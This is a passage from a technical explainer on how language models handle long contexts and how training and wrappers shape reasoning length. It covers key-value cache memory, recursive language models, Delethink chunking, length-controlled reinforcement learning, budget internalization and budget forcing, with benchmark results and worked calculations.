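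Forty billion tokens is about 0.1 percent of the 30 trillion in the example model's pretraining. The share of computation is somewhat larger, since a token in a full 128,000-token sequence takes about 2.5 times as much computation on average once attention is included. Some methods use much less training. *AdaRoPE* (2026) used 600 million tokens of books to train small matrices added to the weights. *TuringLLM* (2026) trained on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, then used YaRN to extend the window to about 524,000 without further training. The range of positions a model can handle is therefore largely learned rather than fixed by the design.

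Memory is a harder constraint. While a model writes, the software keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache. If the example model keeps 2,048 numbers of 16 bits per layer, the cache takes

- per token: 36 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 147 kilobytes
- for a full window: 128,000 × 147 kilobytes ≈ 19 gigabytes

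The weights themselves take 8 gigabytes, so a phone that can hold the model may have no room for a full window.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek changed the architecture of its V4 models to reduce the computation and memory that long contexts require (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Some layers merge the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one and attend only to the most relevant merged entries, up to 1,024 in the larger model. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the results. The latest 128 tokens also stay available uncompressed. With a million tokens in the window, the larger V4 model uses 27 percent as much computation per token and 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. The V4 models were pretrained with these layers, and a wrapper could not add them to a finished model.

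### How much of the window works

A model's advertised window is the longest input it accepts, and its usable window is the longest input on which it still does a given task about as well as on a short one. Qin and colleagues cite RULER, a 2024 benchmark on which the usable length of most models rarely exceeded half the advertised length. *Context Rot*, a 2025 test of 18 models by the database company Chroma, found that the models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

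The best models have since closed most of this gap for one kind of task. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives the OpenAI model's window as 1,050,000 tokens. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on MRCR, which tests whether a model can reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages in a long text. Astra scored 100 percent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on texts of up to a million, compared with 91.5 and 73.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

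Finding one passage takes about the same amount of reasoning however long the text is. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares this with tasks where the work grows with length. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels, so the work grows in proportion to the length. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length. GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token window, did well on single-passage searches when the text fit in the window. It scored 44 percent on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 percent on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000, about an eighth of its window.

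Qin and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary documents. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and located the passages that support each answer. One of their measures is dispersion:

dispersion = (other text between the first and last supporting passages) / (all other text)

Suppose a 100,000-token report contains two supporting passages of 500 tokens each, with 39,000 tokens between them. The report has 99,000 tokens outside those passages, so the dispersion is 39,000 / 99,000, or about 0.39. Two other measures are scope, the share of the text that supports the answer, and depth, the number of reasoning steps that must be done in sequence.

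Across four models, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of length within a task lowered the predicted score by 1.7 percentage points. The same move lowered it by 2.1 points for scope, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Length reduced the score more when the evidence was widely spread (2.0 points) than when it was less spread (1.1). These differences are modest and the study is observational, though Qin and colleagues describe the decline on dispersed evidence as sharp. Depth lowered the score by 2.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, and by only 0.7 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, so a budget model may have more trouble with long texts that call for several steps.

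Part of the shortfall inside the window depends on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek-AI tested its V4 models with and without written reasoning, on the same weights. At a million tokens, the larger model scored 44.7 on MRCR when it answered directly and 83.3 when it reasoned first. On CorpusQA, whose questions require calculations across many documents, reasoning raised the smaller model's score from 15.5 to 59.3 percent. A developer who tested only direct answers would have greatly underestimated the usable window. Even with reasoning, retrieval was stable only up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly beyond that.

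### Summaries, notes and recursive calls

The simplest wrapper for a long task waits until the window is nearly full, has the model summarize the contents, and continues from the summary. OpenAI notes that each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, its programming tool, Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. This works like retrieving missing facts, except that the model searches its own past work.

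Zhang and colleagues keep the whole input outside the window from the start. Their wrapper, a recursive language model, works in a loop:

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python program. The model sees only its length, a short opening extract and instructions for reading parts of it.
2. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and, where useful, calls a language model on each piece.
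3. The software runs the code and keeps the results as variables. It shows the model only a shortened version of anything printed.
4. The model writes more code until it has stored a final answer.

The code can start thousands of calls in a loop, so the model doesn't have to write out each request. The final answer can also be longer than the window, because the program can join the pieces.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires combining facts from several of 1,000 documents.

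| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Python, no calls on pieces | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive calls, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the window and letting the model search it with code. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, scored 94 percent when it had the documents in a file. Calling a model on pieces of the text mattered more for the other two tasks, which require reading and labeling almost every line. The comparison is somewhat unfair to summaries, because the very small GPT-5-nano wrote them. One level of recursion cost $0.99 per BrowseComp-Plus question on average, while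 having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75.

A Python interpreter adds exact computation, which makes this an augmenting wrapper, but the model has to be able to use it. Qwen3-8B did poorly as a recursive model until Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from a much larger Qwen model. Its scores on the four main tasks then rose by a median of 28 percent, even though the examples came from other tasks. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, often wrote code with syntax errors, and extra levels of recursion spread the errors to more calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and long delays, so the benefit GPT-5 got from three levels doesn't carry over to every model.

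*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared wrappers on four harder tasks with inputs of about 100,000 tokens or more, which the models could also read directly. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60 percent when it read the input directly, at $0.82 per problem. With mini-swe-agent, which gives the model files and a command line, it averaged 68 percent at the same cost. When run as a recursive model, it averaged 53.5 percent at $4.30 per problem.

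Weaker models generally gained more from wrappers. Qwen3.8-27B solved none of the problems by direct reading but 38.5 percent with OpenCode, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 40.5 percent with the same wrapper. Its cost rose from $0.34 to $7.06 per problem, so a developer who chose the model to save money would lose the saving. Kimi K2.6 never got above 1.5 percent with any wrapper.

### Reasoning in fixed-size chunks

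A model's own reasoning can also fill the window. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, avoid this with a method they call Delethink. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. The software then clears the window and restarts the model with the original question and the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning. It also keeps the first 100 or so tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. Each later chunk therefore adds 4,000 new tokens, and with five chunks the total is

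8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens

although the model never has more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in view. In the example model, the cache for that reasoning would take 1.2 gigabytes instead of 3.5.

The researchers trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, by reinforcement learning in this setting. On competition mathematics it matched or beat the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. It also outscored a version trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens by 5.5 percent, so it was using the extra length. Given more tokens than in training, the chunked model kept improving up to 128,000, while the ordinary models leveled off near their training limits. Another 150 training steps with 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens, brought it to 49 percent on the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

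Much of this needed no training. Before any reinforcement learning, R1-Distill 1.5B did about as well in chunks of 8,000 tokens as with its full reasoning in view, and on the AIME it did better in chunks when allowed enough tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that it stopped less often because each fresh window appeared to leave more room. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also untrained for the method, came close to their normal scores with chunks of 16,000 tokens but fell behind with 8,000.

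Training with chunks raised the small model's accuracy above this starting point, but ordinary training did too, so little of the gain came from the chunks. Training mattered more for very short chunks. With 2,000 tokens per chunk, the model started far behind and improved during training but did not catch up. The clearest advantage of chunks was faster training. At an average of about 94,000 tokens of reasoning, the researchers estimate that training on a single H100 chip would take 7 months with chunks and 27 without. Below about 32,000 tokens, chunks can be slower because the model has to reread the carried text at each restart.

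The method works when the last few thousand tokens contain everything the next step needs. In mathematics they often do, since an intermediate result can replace the work that led to it. Crosswords are less suitable because the model has to keep the whole grid and all the words found so far. The larger models remained competitive on crosswords without training, but crosswords showed the method's limits most clearly.

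### Why some tasks split cheaply

Suppose the example model has to find the largest payment in the archive of 1.28 million tokens. A wrapper cuts the archive into ten parts that each fill the window, asks the model for the largest payment in each part, and compares the ten answers. This takes ten window-sized reads, ignoring the room needed for the question and the reply. The largest payment in the archive must also be the largest in its own part, so splitting the archive doesn't change the answer.

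Now suppose that any two passages might contradict each other and that the model has to see both to notice. Ten separate reads would miss every contradiction between passages in different parts. The wrapper can instead cut the archive into 20 blocks of 64,000 tokens and read them two at a time:

- calls: 20 × 19 / 2 = 190
- tokens read: 190 × 128,000 ≈ 24 million

Each block appears in 19 of the calls, so the model also sees every pair of passages within a block. Smaller blocks in better groupings would reduce the number of calls somewhat, but never below about 100, because one window can hold only about a hundredth of all the pairs. The number of calls grows with the square of the archive's length, and an archive twice as long would take 780.

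A longer window doesn't eliminate this work, because attention also compares every token with all the earlier ones. By the formulas used earlier for parameters and attention, a version of the example model with a window of 1.28 million tokens would need about 1.6 × 10^17 operations to read the archive once. The 190 calls take about 4.8 × 10^17, three times as many, while the ten reads for the largest payment take only 2.5 × 10^16. Splitting the archive therefore reduces computation unless the task requires comparing distant passages, in which case it increases it.

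Many tasks about pairs are easier than this, because a short label for each passage is enough to match them. To find two invoices with the same number, the model can read each part once and list the invoice numbers, and ordinary code can find the duplicates. This probably explains why recursive calls did so well on OOLONG-Pairs, where a program can form the pairs once the calls have labeled the entries.

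Pham and colleagues designed a task in which labels of this kind aren't enough. It contains 200 short programs, and the model has to find the five pairs whose outputs always match. The recursive wrapper used its calls to work out what each program was for, then grouped the programs by purpose. But each group contained near-copies with slightly different behavior, so thousands of tokens of code still needed close comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2 percent of these problems with recursive calls, at $7.86 each, and 44 percent by direct reading, at $0.78 each.

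Another of their tasks looks just as hard but has a cheap solution. Among 700 memos, 15 contain a claim that conflicts with facts elsewhere, and finding each conflict requires combining two other memos. With mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol collected the facts into a table and wrote a script to check every claim against it. This solved all the problems at $0.58 each, while reading the memos directly solved 44 percent at $1.17 each. The facts were simple enough to all fit in a table.

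### What a short summary loses

A summary, a set of notes and the 4,000 tokens that Delethink carries forward all have a fixed capacity. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a 500-token summary can carry at most about 8,600 bits. Suppose a block lists 4,000 customers with three unrelated yes-or-no facts about each, or 12,000 bits in all. There are more possible blocks than summaries, so some different blocks must have the same summary. A later call that sees only the summary can't tell those blocks apart, however large the model is. Readable English carries far less than 17 bits per token, so the practical limit is much lower.

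The loss depends on when the wrapper receives the question. If the task from the start is to count how many customers have canceled, each block needs to pass on only one number. If the question comes after the model has written the summary, the model has to predict which details will matter. Summarizing the summary can't restore lost details and may remove more.

The recursive wrapper and the searchable windows in Codex avoid this loss by keeping the original text. The model must then find the right passages again, which is difficult when no single passage looks relevant. On the memo task, Pham and colleagues also tried a wrapper that searched for memos with similar meaning. It often found related memos but not the two that together exposed the error, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 6 percent of the problems with this wrapper.

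## How training teaches a model to reason briefly and stop

A larger context window would not make the example model reason for longer, because it learned in training to stop after about 4,000 tokens.

### Stopping as a prediction

If a model gave the token that closes its reasoning a probability of 1 in 4,000 at every position, its reasoning would average 4,000 tokens. Training that raised the probability to 1 in 1,000 would cut the average to 1,000. In a real model the probability varies with the text, and we expect it to be far higher just after the model has checked a result than halfway through a calculation.

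*Brief Is Better* (2026) measured how often models stop on their own in tasks that require calling the right software function. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had up to 256 tokens for reasoning, it stopped early in 68 percent of cases and averaged 184 tokens. Its accuracy peaked at 86 percent with a limit of 32 tokens and fell as the limit rose, so stopping early isn't always a flaw.

The words a model chooses along the way also affect how much reasoning follows. A paragraph that begins "Alternatively" usually leads to more text than one that begins "So the answer is". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, use this to shorten reasoning without changing the model's weights. They train a small separate network to estimate, for each possible next token, how much reasoning would remain. If L is the remaining length and b is the number of tokens left in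 the budget, the software picks the next token with

P(token | budget) ∝ P(token) × P(L ≤ b | token)

Suppose the model gives "Alternatively" a probability of 0.8 and "So" a probability of 0.2, and the estimated chance of finishing in time is 10 percent after "Alternatively" and 90 percent after "So". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.08 and 0.18, so after rescaling, "So" has a 69 percent chance. The software makes this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph.

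On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 72.6 percent with its full reasoning, which averaged about 7,700 tokens. With guidance, it scored 56.7 percent on about 2,900 tokens, compared with 40 percent when the software cut the reasoning off at a similar length. A model can use a small budget better if it reasons more briefly from the start. Training that rewards short answers might therefore teach a model to do this as well as to stop earlier.

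### Short examples and rewards for length

If the reasoning in supervised fine-tuning examples is about 500 tokens long, the model becomes more likely to stop reasoning near that length on similar problems.

Developers have a good reason to train models on short examples. Zhu and Li describe a finding that reasoning models usually reach the correct answer in their first solution and gain little accuracy from the checks and alternative solutions that follow. Outcome efficiency is the share of its tokens a model has used when it first reaches the correct answer. If that happens at token 1,500 of 6,000, the outcome efficiency is 25 percent. But a developer needs an answer key to trim examples at that point. The model has no key when it is in use, so trimmed examples may teach it to stop before checking a wrong answer.

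In reinforcement learning, the length of a model's replies can change a lot even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. When only the final answer earned a reward, the replies shrank almost to nothing. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning made them grow without limit, and adding a length penalty as well kept their length stable.

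*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested a reward that favors long answers:

reward = L / L_max + correctness

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer of the maximum allowed length earns as much as a correct answer of almost no length. By the 54th training step, 52.9 percent of the model's answers exceeded the length limit.

### Why a reasoning cap shortens answers

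Developers cap the length of each attempt in training to save computation. An attempt that reaches the cap has no final answer, so the checking program gives it zero, even if the reasoning was sound. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show what this does to the average reward on a problem:

average reward = P(finishes) × P(correct, if it finishes)

Training can raise the average reward by making the model finish more often or by making its finished answers more accurate. Suppose 60 percent of attempts finish and 70 percent of those are correct, for an average reward of 0.42. If the model reasons more briefly, so that 95 percent finish but only 60 percent of those are correct, the average rises to 0.57 even though the finished answers are less accurate.

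He and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a cap of 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40 percent of attempts hit the cap. Over the first 100 steps, that share fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among finished attempts dropped and started to improve only later. Part of the drop may have come from a change in the mix of finished attempts, since hard problems take longer and would have been missing from that group at the start.

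The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts reach the correct answer within the cap and the other six hit it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each short attempt gets an advantage of +1.7 and each long one gets −0.6. Training then makes every token of the short attempts more likely, including the stop token, and every token of the long attempts less likely, including any good reasoning. If all eight attempts hit the cap, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

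A developer could leave the cut-off attempts out of the calculation. When He and colleagues did this, accuracy among finished attempts rose, but more and more attempts hit the cap. Given 32,000 tokens, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, so they kept giving cut-off attempts zero reward.

A cap has more effect the more often the model reaches it. In *PAEC* (2026), only about a tenth of the attempts hit the cap at the start of training, and that share soon fell. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Light-R1's answers converged to about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000, and DAPO's to about 5,000 under a cap of 16,000.

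### Training a model to obey a stated length

A developer can also put the desired length in the prompt and train the model to follow it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and added a sentence to each mathematics problem that told it how many tokens to think for. The reward was

reward = C − 0.0003 × |target − length|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and one that misses by 3,300 earns almost nothing. The researchers drew the targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and trained for 700 steps.

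They then trained for another 120 steps with a reward that treats the stated number as a maximum:

reward = C × clip( α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter correct answer earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. The reward falls gradually beyond the limit, so the model can still learn from answers that are slightly too long.

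On mathematics, the average length came within about 3 percent of the target. Individual answers missed by more, but the long and short ones cancelled out in the average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18 percent. On subjects outside the training data, the average length missed the target by 20 to 40 percent.

This control reduced accuracy only slightly. The version that treats the number as a maximum matched the accuracy of the same model trained under a plain 4,000-token cap. It averaged 46.2 percent on four mathematics tests with about 720 tokens per answer, while a Qwen model of the same size that was not trained in long reasoning scored 41.0 percent with about 750.

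The length stated in the prompt also changed the style of the reasoning. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. The same weights can therefore produce several styles of reasoning, depending on a number in the prompt. L1's targets stopped at 4,000 tokens, though, so these results don't show whether such a model can still use 20,000.

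NAVER, a South Korean internet company, used the same approach with much longer budgets in a released model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which each prompt stated one of five limits, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Training used L1's first reward for about 300 steps and its second for about 100. This came after an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, so the developers added length control to a model that could already reason.

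Other developers offer named settings instead of a number. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi-K2.5* compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a high thinking level. Kimi K2.5 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, according to Microsoft Azure's *FW Kimi K2.5*. Users can't tell from a label such as "high" how the setting works. The developer may have trained the model to respond to the setting, as NAVER did, or the software may only change when it cuts off the reasoning, as Qwen3's adjustable threshold does.

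### What a fixed cap did to three small models

A model trained under a single cap has no such choice of budgets. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users later allow it more tokens. The study used three models that could already reason at length, each with four to five billion active parameters: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

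The researchers trained them on competition mathematics with GRPO for up to 300 steps. They capped responses at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for Qwen and 1,000 or 2,000 for the other two, deliberately shorter than the models usually needed. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong or cut-off answer earned 0. They ran each of the six conditions three times with different random seeds. They then tested the models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with limits of up to 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.

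| Token limit in the test | Qwen3.5-4B before training | After training with a 4,000 cap | After training with an 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Mean length at the 64,000 limit | 27,300 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 6,200 tokens |

The model trained with a 4,000-token cap scored 34.8 points higher than the starting model at 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower at 64,000. Above the cap, the starting model keeps using more tokens and improving, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this effect budget internalization. It is consistent with the Delethink experiments, where ordinary models leveled off near their training limits.

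In all 18 runs, training improved scores at smaller token budgets and lowered them at larger ones. When trained with a 1,000-token cap, Gemma gained 10.9 points at 1,000 tokens and lost 24.8 at 16,000, while Nemotron gained 23.3 and lost 25.4. An evaluator who tested only at the training cap would have seen six improvements and no losses. However, a developer who never plans to allow more than 16,000 tokens would be right to prefer either trained Qwen model for these problems.

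The effect also appeared when the researchers instead trained each model on 15,000 puzzles and other problems generated by programs, then tested it on the AIME again. Qwen with a 4,000-token cap gained 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens and lost 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2,000-token cap and still lost 10.6 at 16,000, so the training can hurt a model at larger token budgets without helping it much at the cap.

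On science and programming, the models trained on mathematics lost less. The table gives the change in Qwen's score at the 64,000-token limit.

| Test | 4,000 cap | 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −30.2 points | −24.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −9.1 points | −2.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −9.0 points | −1.0 point |

Nemotron even improved on GPQA, by 1 to 4 points. With the 8,000-token cap, Qwen's average answer fell from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on GPQA and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less reasoning than the starting model spends on them. If so, training a budget model to reason briefly would be worthwhile for such tasks but not for competition mathematics.

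### How much of the gain comes from finishing

The gains at low limits look larger than they are, because the starting Qwen model never finished an AIME answer within 4,000 tokens. It might have been able to solve some of the problems but run out of tokens before answering. To check, the researchers used budget forcing, which inserts the token that ends reasoning and a cue such as "Final Answer:" when the model reaches the limit, then allows a short reply.

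| Test, with about 4,000 tokens of reasoning | Starting model | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained with a 4,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |

The comparison slightly favors the forced model, which had extra tokens for its answer: 120 on the AIME, 16 on GPQA and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, nearly all the apparent gain from training came from giving an answer at all, which a wrapper could have made the model do without changing its weights.

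On the AIME, forcing the starting model to stop at the same length as the trained model recovered only about a quarter of the gain from training. The trained model got much further in 4,000 tokens, so training must have taught it to reason more concisely and not merely changed where it stops.

### Which part of the training causes the loss

Zavidnyi and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time, using Qwen3.5-4B with the 8,000-token cap. The numbers are changes in AIME score from the starting model.

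| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Cut-off attempts left out | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Cut-off attempts forced to answer | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Stronger pull toward the starting model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short examples | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on artificially cut examples | +9.3 | −38.4 |

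Each row comes from a single training run, and the 95 percent intervals for individual scores extend up to about 11 points in either direction. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the largest differences are well outside that range.

The choice of training problems determines how often attempts hit the cap. The starting model ran past 8,000 tokens on 24 percent of its GSM8K answers and on 79 percent of its answers to the standard training problems. Training on GSM8K penalized long reasoning less often, and the model kept more of its ability at 64,000 tokens, but it also learned less.

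Leaving out the cut-off attempts removed the punishment for long reasoning, but the loss was nearly as large as before, probably because the attempts that still earned rewards were all short. GRPO also divides each attempt's effect by its length, which gives short correct answers more weight per token, but removing that division barely changed the loss.

When an attempt reached the cap during training, the software closed the reasoning, allowed up to 120 more tokens for an answer, and rewarded the answer if it was correct. This removed almost all the loss in long reasoning, but it also removed the gain. The resulting model scored within about 3 points of the starting model at every limit, so this training may have protected long reasoning simply by teaching the model very little.

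At the stronger setting, β = 0.01, the KL penalty from Li and Liu's formula reduced both the improvement and the loss of long reasoning. At β = 0.001, the results were almost the same as with no penalty. A developer who wants to keep the long reasoning therefore has to give up a substantial part of the improvement.

The two fine-tuning runs compare training on reasoning that ended naturally with training on reasoning that was cut off. Both used correct solutions written by the model itself, with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In the first run's examples, the model had finished within that length on its own. In the second run's examples, it had gone on for longer, so the researchers cut the reasoning at token 4,096, forced an answer and kept the example if the answer was correct.

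Fine-tuning on the cut examples lowered the score at 64,000 tokens from 78.8 to 40.4 percent, a larger drop than reinforcement learning caused. Budget internalization therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The model learns from the cut examples to answer before finishing its work, on problems where it would normally have continued.

The natural examples did no damage, but they barely changed the scores. They come from problems the model could already finish quickly, so they contain little that would change its behavior on hard ones. Short, complete solutions to hard problems might still improve scores at low limits without damaging long reasoning.

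### Forcing the trained model to continue

If training had only taught the model to stop early, making it keep reasoning should restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap. They discarded the model's answer, removed the token that ended its reasoning, added the word "Wait" and let it continue. They repeated this up to four times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

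At that limit, the AIME score did not change, while GPQA rose by 2.7 points and LiveCodeBench by 5.0. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, forcing lowered the AIME score by 36 points, nearly to zero, because the additional text left no room for the answer. The researchers conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning and did more than teach it to stop early.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a simple view of behavioral limits. The architecture did not change, and the starting weights could solve 78 percent of the problems, so the limit comes from training. Yet removing the stop, the most obvious remedy for a stopping habit, did not recover any of the lost performance in mathematics.

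However, the test was a weak one for the question of whether the model can still reason at length. Forcing added only about 2,600 tokens on average:

- missing reasoning: 27,300 − 5,000 = 22,300 tokens
- share that forcing supplied: 2,600 / 22,300 ≈ 12 percent

Four insertions of "Wait" therefore brought the forced model's reasoning to only about 7,600 tokens. The starting model scored only 7.8 percent with a limit of 8,000 tokens and made nearly all its progress beyond that point. A fair test of the lost ability would have to examine reasoning of 20,000 tokens or more.

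The kind of reasoning also matters. In an example from Zavidnyi and colleagues, the model had already solved a logarithm problem correctly. After each "Wait", it checked the same result again, and then wrote that it was confident. Rechecking is reasonable when the answer is right, but this example doesn't show what the model does after a mistake. If it also just rechecks wrong answers, more tokens will help little unless something makes it try another approach.

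There is still strong evidence that training changed how the model reasons, mainly from the earlier AIME comparison. The trained model scored 35.9 percent within 4,000 tokens, while the starting model scored 9.4 percent when forced to answer at about the same length. It is less certain that the trained model has lost the ability to reason for longer. It may still have that ability but seldom begin the kind of reasoning that uses it. One test would be to give the trained model the first 10,000 tokens of the starting model's reasoning and see whether it can continue it.

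### Stating the budget in the prompt

Telling a model how many tokens it has makes little difference unless training has taught it what the number means. Zavidnyi and colleagues told the starting Qwen model it had a budget of 4,000 tokens while allowing it 64,000. Its average output fell only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens. It also averaged 23,400 when the stated budget was 16,000.

They then trained separate models with the budget always stated. The model trained with a 4,000-token budget learned to answer more briefly even when the test prompt didn't state a budget. Without the statement, it averaged 5,600 tokens and scored 52.2 percent on the AIME, compared with 76.1 percent for the starting model in the same experiment. Adding the statement shortened its answers to 2,500 tokens and lowered its score to 38.3 percent.

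Each of these models was trained on only one budget, so nothing taught it to reason differently under another. The finding therefore doesn't show that effort settings fail. L1 and HyperCLOVA X THINK were trained on many budgets. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that such training might prevent budget internalization by tying short reasoning to a particular instruction, but they did not test this.

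### Raising the cap again

Further training might restore what the model lost under the cap, and trying it would take little compute. At 256 attempts per step, 300 steps with a 4,000-token cap would use at most about 307 million tokens, or a hundred-thousandth of the 30 trillion used to pretrain the example model. Longer attempts would take more compute, but still far less than a new pretraining run.

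Zavidnyi and colleagues did not attempt this. They propose that future work could prevent the loss by training with several caps or by keeping long successful answers among the rewarded ones.

The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who raised the cap during training. With a first-stage cap of 8,000 tokens, their 7-billion-parameter model's average answer on the 2024 AIME fell from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens. As they raised the cap over two further stages, answers grew longer and more accurate. In a separate experiment, they trained one model at 16,000 tokens throughout and another at 8,000 before raising its cap to 16,000. The second model caught up within about 500 steps of the change. DeepScaleR also improved each time its cap rose, from 8,000 to 16,000 and then to 24,000, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*.

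These results show that a model can relearn to write long answers after a period of short ones. They don't show that it can recover lost accuracy, because He and colleagues' model scored about as well with 32,000 tokens after the first stage as it had before training. One reason may be that its cap was less severe. About 40 percent of its attempts hit the cap at the start, whereas Zavidnyi and colleagues' starting model exceeded 8,000 tokens on 79 percent of its training answers.

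## What a wrapper gains by making a model think longer or try again

Raising a reasoning cap takes more training. A developer who can't retrain a model can still use a wrapper to keep it reasoning when it would normally stop, or to run it several times and choose among the answers.

### Blocking the stop

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long a model reasons. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. If the model was about to end its reasoning too soon, software outside the model blocked the closing token and added "Wait", repeating this as often as needed. At an upper limit, the software closed the reasoning and made the model answer.

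In one example, the model counted the letter r in "raspberry", reached two and tried to stop. The wrapper added "Wait", and the model reread the question, counted again and answered three.

Forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or two more of the 30 problems, and on GPQA Diamond from 56.6 to 59.6 percent, or about six more of the 198 questions. The choice of word seemed to matter, but the evidence is thin. When the software blocked the stop twice, the model solved one more AIME problem than with normal reasoning if the software added "Wait", and no more if it added "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing. The gains flattened after about six rounds, and blocking the stop too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

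Later tests on smaller models mostly had the opposite result. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2 percent with its normal 385 tokens of reasoning, 87.3 percent with 1,100, and 70.3 percent with 15,980. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three mathematics tests.

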